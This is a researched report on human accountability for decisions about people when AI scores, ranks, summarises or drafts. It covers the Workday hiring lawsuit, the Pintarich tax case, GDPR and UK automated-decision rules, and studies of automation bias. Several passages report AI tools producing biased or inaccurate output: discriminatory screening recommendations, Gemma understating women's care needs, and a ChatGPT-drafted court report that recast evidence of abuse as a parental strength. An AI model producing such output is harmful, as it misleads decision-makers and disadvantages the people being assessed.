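# Keeping a named person accountable for decisions about people when AI assists

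## What it means for a person to make and own a decision about someone

Organisations make decisions about individuals, such as whom to interview, whose benefit to stop and which account to close. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) in these decisions to score, rank, recommend, summarise or draft. Keeping a person accountable for such a decision means that someone identifiable weighs the case, reaches the conclusion and answers for it, whatever the software contributed. Administrative, data protection and discrimination law all bear on this practice, but they differ on what counts as a decision and who has made it.

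That disagreement is central to a current American lawsuit. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, and Mobley concluded that no person had read his application. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, including his argument that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed a collective claim of age discrimination, finding that Mobley had adequately alleged a common policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

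Workday and Mobley disagree about who rejected him. In court filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says recruiters and hiring managers at each employer chose whom to reject. Mobley says the software did. No court has yet found either account true. Workday also argues that, for most of the 15,000 or more people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Judge Lin will hear the company's motions in March 2027.

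Any one of those rejections could have come about in three ways. The software may have compared the CV with the job advertisement, found too poor a match and sent the email, in which case the AI decided. It may have ranked the applicants for a recruiter who then chose among them, so that the AI recommended and a person decided. Or it may have summarised each CV in a few lines for the recruiter, so that the AI prepared material and a person decided. Recommending and preparing are both assistive uses, but they influence the recruiter differently. A ranking gives the recruiter a view of the applicant, while a summary determines which facts the recruiter sees.

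The arrangement depends on how the customer uses the product as well as on the product itself. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the software's features, and a customer that interviews only the top of a ranked list gives it more power than one that reads every application. An applicant cannot tell from outside which arrangement an employer has. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday itself argued that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

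The question "Who decided?" also combines three separate things. To make a decision is to weigh the case and reach a conclusion. To own it is to give reasons for it, correct it if it proves wrong and bear the consequences of having made it. To be legally liable for it is to be the party, usually an organisation, that a court or regulator can order to pay or to put things right. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Rejecting Your CV Because of Your Age or Race?* notes that employers stay responsible for complying with discrimination law whatever tool they use. If Judge Lin holds that Workday was the employers' agent, Workday may be liable as well. Such a ruling would still not identify anyone who had read Mobley's application and could explain what was wrong with it.

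### Whether an unread letter is a decision

In an Australian tax case, making a decision was almost completely separate from owning it. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, spoke to both men and then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The template produced a letter dated 8 December with a Deputy Commissioner's name on it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money relying on the letter, and he paid that amount on time.

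Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He testified that he had made no decision about the interest, because he believed (wrongly) that he lacked the authority. The tax office later demanded a further A$344,604.90.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that no decision to cancel the interest on Pintarich's tax debt had been made, because such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. They agreed with Pintarich that the natural reading of the letter he received was that the payment would clear his debt, but nobody had reached that conclusion. They accepted that the result might look unfair, and thought that such a mismatch between the outward act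 and the mental process was "unlikely to arise very often".

The third judge, Kerr, dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was on his desk, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr saw no difference between this and an official dictating a letter, getting it back with an error and signing it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately been thinking, people could not rely on anything it sent. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, because agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions and the expectation that a human mental process precedes each one "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In October 2018 the High Court refused permission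 for a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, so the majority's view stands (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

The ruling's reach is limited because the software was a letter template and not AI, the power came from a single tax statute, and the majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not fit every legal issue. Even so, both approaches have drawbacks when an organisation's systems send letters that none of its staff have read. On the majority's reasoning, an agency may be able to say afterwards that it never decided. Kerr's reasoning protects the recipient better because it holds the agency to what it sent, but it drops the requirement that someone has thought about the case. Pintarich's letter carried the name of a senior official who had not considered his request, and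 the officer who had discussed it with him had not finished considering it. An organisation that wants someone to have reached a conclusion needs to make sure that has happened before it sends the letter.

### Solely automated and assisted decisions in law

Under European data protection law, once a decision exists, the test is whether a person played a real part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or an effect of similar weight. "Automated processing" includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's traits or likely behaviour. Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions as they appeared in Britain's former version of the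 article, which was worded slightly differently: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must offer safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

Although the text grants a right, regulators enforce it as a ban. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 because its systems had suspended or permanently blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without a person making the decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

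The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the inherited Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The articles are in the chapter of the UK GDPR headed *Rights of the data subject*, and their provisions are as follows.

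- Article 22A draws the line. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, which in brief means no review by someone able and authorised to change the outcome before it takes effect. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.
- Article 22B keeps two prohibitions. An organisation may not take a significant decision by automated means alone using special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or there is a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. Nor may it do so on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law has approved in advance.
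- Article 22C sets the safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the result.
- Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They can therefore move the line itself.

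A British employer that meets these conditions and has a lawful basis for using the data may now let software reject applicants outright. An employer in the EU must still fit one of the three exceptions. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing text remains in force.

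The EU and UK rules on solely automated decisions both stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. In the UK, Article 22C lets an applicant demand human review if software alone rejects them, but not if a recruiter rejects them after studying the software's ranking, even if the recruiter relied mostly on that ranking. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, notes that organisations still have duties under data protection and other legislation. Discrimination law also covers assisted decisions. In the EU, the AI Act may classify recruitment tools as high-risk even where a human formally decides, although National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties.

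Organisations also misjudge whether their tools support decisions or make them. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that people were often not meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding does not give a rate for employers in general, but it does show that an employer's description of a tool as "support" is weak evidence that a person makes the decision.

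### A rule for the decisions the law leaves out

An organisation can cover assisted decisions with a rule of its own. It has three parts:

1. A named person decides. For each decision about an individual, an identified person (the named decision-maker) weighs the case, reaches the conclusion and answers for it. The system owner, who answers for the tool and its use in general, does not fill this role by owning the tool.
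2. Assistance counts as influence. The organisation assumes that a score, ranking, summary or draft may have shaped the outcome, even where the decision-maker was free to ignore it.
3. Sensitive areas are closed unless someone opens them expressly. In the classes of decision that the organisation lists, AI may not even assist until a designated body has recorded its permission for one stated use, with conditions.

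The first part ensures that a person has actually reached a conclusion, which was missing in Pintarich's case. Under the second, a tool's influence still matters when a person's involvement is meaningful, whereas under Article 22 it does not. The third prohibits by default, as Article 22B does, but it covers much more. Article 22B restricts only solely automated decisions, mostly according to the kind of data they use. The third part also excludes AI assistance, and it applies according to the kind of decision. An organisation's legal duties still apply.

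One reason to adopt such a rule is that people affected by a decision, such as a driver who loses his income or an applicant who is turned down for a job, have a fair claim to hear why from someone who knows. Uber's drivers did not know that software was making the decisions, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that this kept them from contesting the outcomes. A score is a poor substitute for an explanation, particularly when no one can say how the software arrived at it.

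Errors in AI scoring are another reason for the person making the decision to look at the evidence herself. When Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two AI recruitment platforms, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI outscored human-written ones despite leaving out obvious information. Results from two products can't be generalised to the whole market, but they do indicate what a decision-maker would need to catch. A recruiter who sees only one score can't tell that a second run would have produced a different one, so she has to read the CV.

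The argument from responsibility is about who answers for a decision after something goes wrong. Workday says its customers are responsible, but a customer could as easily blame the software, and a recruiter could blame the ranking. Naming the decision-maker in advance makes this harder, but if that person had no real power to decide, the organisation has only found someone to blame.

The main objection to having a person decide is that they may decide worse than the tool. People get tired and have prejudices, and an algorithm may be more accurate at some tasks, though the evidence is mixed and depends heavily on the task. This objection most weakens the argument from error, because a reviewer who overrules good recommendations adds mistakes. It does less damage to the arguments from reasons and responsibility, because people can't learn the reasons for a decision from a score, even an accurate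 one. Another way to meet those two arguments is to let the tool decide and give everyone a right to human review afterwards, which is roughly what Britain now permits. That would be cheaper and perhaps more accurate. But it leaves rejected applicants to spot errors, usually without having seen the score or the other applications. They also have to know that software made the decision before they can ask for a review.

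## How an AI score or recommendation changes what a person decides

Treating AI assistance as influence makes sense only if scores and recommendations change what people decide. Researchers have tested this on online volunteers, recruiters, bankers, judges and child welfare staff, and decisions usually moved towards the tool's output. The size of the shift varied widely, and decisions improved in some studies but not others. Much of the evidence comes from American bail courts, which have used risk scores for years and keep records of what released defendants went on to do.

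### How advice influences a decision

Advice should influence people by informing them. A recruiter who missed a relevant qualification has good reason to change her mind when software points it out. But anchoring, automation bias, selective use of advice and a shift in her own standards can also change her decision, whether or not the advice is good.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgement. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 out of 100 before she opens the CV will tend to start from 62 and adjust, usually by too little. Sentencing guidelines, which long predate current AI, can have a similar effect. In Maryland, people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these mistakes to separate the effect of the number from the facts of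 the case. Mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed. The judges may have been deferring to the guidelines' authority as well as anchoring on the number, and the two would look the same in court records.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. A recruiter makes an error of omission if she never opens a strong application because the software did not flag it. She makes an error of commission if the software marks a licence as missing and she rejects the applicant, even though the CV plainly lists it. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on tools. In a well-known example, airline pilots in highly automated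 cockpits sometimes relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves.

People can also trust a tool too little. Many people stop following software after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Studies of it have mostly asked people to predict behaviour, whereas studies of automation bias have mostly used tasks with an answer that someone could in principle find out, such as diagnosing a fault. Hiring and bail decisions both involve predicting behaviour, so the people making them may not always defer to the tool.

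People may also give advice more weight when it fits what they already believe. A recruiter with doubts about an applicant can take a low score as confirmation but dismiss a high one as an error. In one study that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An organisation may struggle to notice this pattern because a decision-maker who regularly departs from the tool appears to be using her own judgement.

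A recommendation can change the standard a person applies even if it tells her nothing new about the case. The clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was calculated. Albright compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group.

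The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this left an increase of 30 to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, whom any judge would already have recognised as low risk.

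Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a judge follows the advice to release someone and that person commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation takes some of the blame. The data fit this explanation but cannot show what judges were thinking, and some judges may have read the recommendation as an instruction. Judges' behaviour around elections also suggests that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

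### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Employers often describe human review as a safeguard against discriminatory software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it works by asking people to screen job applicants with the help of racially biased recommendations. The study analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The decisions covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status and well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

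For each decision, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was an unqualified decoy. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT and asked a separate group of people to rate them, so that the other four candidates were about equally qualified. They signalled race through the candidates' names and memberships of student and heritage groups. Participants who avoided the decoy had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

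Everyone made the first choice without AI. In the next three rounds, participants saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, while severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set a realistic level of moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three language models and measured how often the models favored white candidates. For some participants, they reversed these rates so that the bias was against white candidates. The researchers simulated all the recommendations instead of using a live AI.

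The table shows how often the simulated AI favoured white candidates and the estimated probability that participants did so.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
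| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

With moderate bias, participants' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Participants resisted severe bias somewhat, but still went along with it roughly 85 to 91% of the time. Most differences between biased and unbiased rounds were statistically significant, but three comparisons involving moderate bias were not.

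Thinking poorly of the advice did little to stop participants from following it. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs after seeing advice severely biased against those candidates. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. People may be better at resisting a bias that they recognise.

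Some participants took an implicit association test before screening and others afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Those who took it first tended to make less stereotyped choices, including a 13% increase in preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs. University of Washington publicity reported that bias "dropped 13%", which overstates the evidence. The order of the tasks significantly changed how job status affected choices overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. An employer would need better evidence before relying on such a test as a safeguard.

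The experiment probably shows the influence of recommendations near its strongest. Because the four candidates were equally good, following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and participants received the same fee whatever they chose. The researchers did not specifically recruit hiring professionals, and every candidate was a man. The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between it and later rounds, though comparing biased with neutral advice avoids this problem. The simulated AI also couldn't explain its recommendations or answer questions, as a current language model can. Those abilities could make real advice either more persuasive or easier to fault.

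Professionals with money at stake followed AI much less closely. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a 2023 experiment, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up sets of numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

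About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice changed the overall pattern of decisions. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. Those with the generic model also discriminated against Italians, and the fair model did not remove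 nationality bias. Advice that rarely determines an individual choice can still change the totals if it consistently favours the same group.

Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without AI. Most would have earned more by following the tool, and making their own choices did not prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool. Adding numbers for five minutes only roughly resembles a job, and the experiment displayed gender and nationality more openly than most employers would. But it shows that warning people about a biased tool may not be enough. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise concludes that organisations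 cannot rely on individual oversight alone and should also monitor outcomes.

### Judges and child welfare screeners

Field studies show what people do with advice when someone's liberty or safety depends on the decision, but most concern tools far simpler than today's AI. One such tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use to inform bail decisions. It adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, be rearrested or commit a violent crime. A local formula then converts the scores into a recommendation.

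In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the PSA in about half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. In each group, about 25% of defendants had to post cash bail, so the score affected which defendants had to post bail more than how many did.

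The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone without cash bail who then got into trouble, or required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, because those defendants were not released without cash bail. But because cases were randomly assigned, both groups contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well. If the judge releases fewer of them without cash bail in one group, the judge must be requiring it from correspondingly more. By this measure, the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy.

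The PSA alone would have made less accurate decisions than the judge for missed court dates and violent crime. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score widened an existing gap between the sexes by making decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky.

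Judges in Utah were harsher than the tool when making first bail decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 of these cases, which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges received the PSA for a random selection of defendants. They released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they had the PSA and 18.3% when they did not. The share of all cases in which they required cash bail despite a recommendation to release was 46.1% with the PSA and 52.7% without it.

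Whether Utah's decisions improved depends on how one weighs the possible harms. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many combinations of values for the harm of cash bail, the harm of crime and the regret of imposing bail unnecessarily. The more harm one attributes to bail, the stronger the case for giving judges the PSA. Under other assumptions, it is unclear whether decisions improved. An employer must likewise decide whether rejecting a good applicant is worse than interviewing a poor one, and a more accurate score would not settle that.

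Risk scores also changed how Virginia's judges sentenced people, but did not clearly achieve what the state wanted. The state introduced scores for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s to keep those at low risk out of prison and jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below and just above the cutoff for a recommendation of an alternative to custody. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because longer sentences for high-risk offenders offset shorter ones for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

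How judges treated young people explains much of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants received high scores, but judges have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for leniency. Following the recommendations fully would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. According to the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to harsher sentences for the young. These judges were pursuing a different goal from the one the tool was designed for, so their overrides should not all be counted as errors.

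Judges in Virginia also used their discretion unequally. They were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, and Black defendants had higher scores on average. Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where judges seemed to respond most to the scores.

The most encouraging evidence that people can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children, based on public records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong information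 into the calculation, often zeros where there should have been a history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to examine what happened when the tool was wrong. Staff had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was mistaken, even when overriding it meant going to a supervisor. They had other evidence, including what the caller had said and the family's records. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the correct history was still available in the county's data systems.

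This result has limits, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and staff still followed some bad recommendations. The researchers analysed past decisions rather than running an experiment, so something else about the affected cases may have contributed. Still, a screener had reason to question a score that conflicted with the information in front of her. Participants in the hiring experiment had no such reason, because the candidates were equally qualified.

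### When the tool predicts better than the person

Research on bail supports the objection that a person may make worse decisions than the tool. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, argue that judges respond to irrelevant details as if they were informative. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation from the published version, in which letting an algorithm decide whom to detain could reduce crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. The paper's simulations suggested that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

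These figures describe what might happen if the algorithm replaced the judge, not what happens when a judge receives its advice and can reject it. The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, since court records contain outcomes only for people judges released. And judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict, as Virginia's did. Even so, potential gains of that size are a serious argument against assuming that human decisions are safer.

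Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested the value of human overrides more directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could see a risk score and a recommendation. The records run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with an estimate of the rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They used the same number so that judges would not look worse merely because they were more lenient.

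On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so the number of overrides alone would not have identified them.

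The more successful judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This evidence about the judges' reasoning is only suggestive, but it gives organisations reason to check whether decision-makers who override a tool know something relevant that it lacks, which adds value, or are reacting to something merely vivid, which tends to do harm.

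Overriding an algorithm may lead to worse hiring decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode a hiring algorithm more often ended up with worse recruits. They also cite research in which algorithmic predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

These findings differ from those of the Dane County trial, where the tool alone did worse than the judge, partly because the researchers compared different things. The Dane County researchers tested the PSA's actual recommendations, and much of its disadvantage came from recommending cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at picking out risky defendants. A tool may rank people well and still have its cutoff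 in the wrong place. An organisation that finds its software ranks applicants well still has to decide how many to interview.

These studies provide strong evidence that AI assistance changes decisions, with effects ranging from a few percentage points in a courtroom to near-complete imitation in an online experiment. Whether it improves decisions depends on how accurate the tool is, what else the decision-maker knows and whether the tool was designed to serve the decision-maker's goal. No single override rate is right for every organisation. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it, while a high rate may mean that people are correcting the tool's errors or introducing their own.

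Nearly all of this evidence concerns averages, and it is much harder to say what happened in a particular case. If a recruiter rejects someone after seeing a low score, even the recruiter may not know whether the score changed the decision. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. But proving that the bias affected a decision requires some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been, and people disagree about that in areas such as fair hiring. The paper's preprint suggests that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

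## How AI-written summaries and drafts change what a person sees

An AI tool can affect a decision without recommending anything, by changing the information a person sees. Suppose a recruiter reads five-line summaries of long CVs. One applicant spent two years caring for her father and passed a professional exam in that time. The summary may leave out the exam, or reduce the two years to "a gap in employment". It may also invent something, such as a dismissal. If the software drafts the rejection email as well, sending it takes less effort than writing a different one. Each of these makes the recruiter more likely to reject the applicant.

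These errors are often harder to notice than a wrong score. In Allegheny County, child welfare staff could question a mistaken score because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. A summary often replaces the records. The recruiter can check the CV for the invented dismissal, if she thinks to. The phrase "a gap in employment" is accurate but incomplete, and gives her no reason to look further. Nothing in the summary shows that the exam is missing, so even a sceptical recruiter would find the omission only by reading the whole CV, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Automation bias makes all of these errors harder to notice.

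AI-written drafts carry a further risk because professionals often work out what they think by writing. A social worker who writes a risk assessment has to fit the facts together and notice where they conflict. If software writes it, she can sign a conclusion she never reached. Something similar happened when the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a letter that nobody had thought through.

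The same concerns apply to "ambient scribes", which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* compares them to another clinician in the room rather than a stenographer, because they select, filter and reword what people said.

### Gender and wording in care records

Some British councils use language models to write and summarise notes about people who need social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such models summarise men's and women's records in the same way. He took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019, BART and T5. This produced 29,616 pairs of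 summaries, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

Gemma made men's health problems sound more serious than women's. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in summaries about men, and more often left out or understated similar needs in women. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it described her as "independent" despite her limitations.

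A social worker would struggle to catch this, because she sees one summary of one person and it may contain nothing false. Rickman could see the pattern only by comparing two versions of the same person's case. The study measured differences in the text, not in the care people received. But councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down someone's needs could lead to that person getting less help.

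Llama 3 did not use different language for men and women. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports that Google's Gemma showed larger gender differences than the 2019 models did, so a newer model is not always fairer. Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation, so the result may not hold for the models councils use today. A council can repeat the test on its own tool by swapping the gender in its records and comparing the summaries.

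### A drafted report in a child protection case

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), gives a full account in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences that did not involve the child, and the court had removed the child from their care under interim orders. The report was supposed to give the worker's own assessment of the risks to the child and of the parents' ability to provide a safe home.

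An early passage in the report recorded that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that the parents had provided, and so presented evidence of danger as one of their strengths.

The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, one of the department's lawyers read it on the day of another hearing. The lawyer noticed the unusual language and the weak risk assessment and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and submitted a replacement. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

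The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, and claimed to have checked and edited its output. The worker denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the denial was probably untrue, partly because colleagues described the worker typing clients' names into ChatGPT during demonstrations. The worker later resigned.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. That count is uncertain because reviewers often could not tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally weak practice, and sometimes disagreed. None of the 100 cases showed a comparable effect on the assessment of risk. One sample described a filthy family home in elaborate detail, including mildew on the bathroom walls and a musty smell. A reader can't tell from such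 a passage whether a worker saw those things.

On 3 September 2024, OVIC's deputy commissioner, Rachel Dixon, found that the department had seriously breached its duties to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. She issued a compliance notice, which it is an offence to disobey. It required the department to:

- direct child protection staff by 24 September 2024 (a week later than the original deadline) not to use web-based generative AI text tools, or ones that connect to an outside provider, for their work;
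- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026;
- scan regularly for similar new tools over the same two years so that it could block those too;
- prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot over the same period;
- tell OVIC when it had taken each step, and report on how well the measures were working every six months from March 2025 to September 2026.

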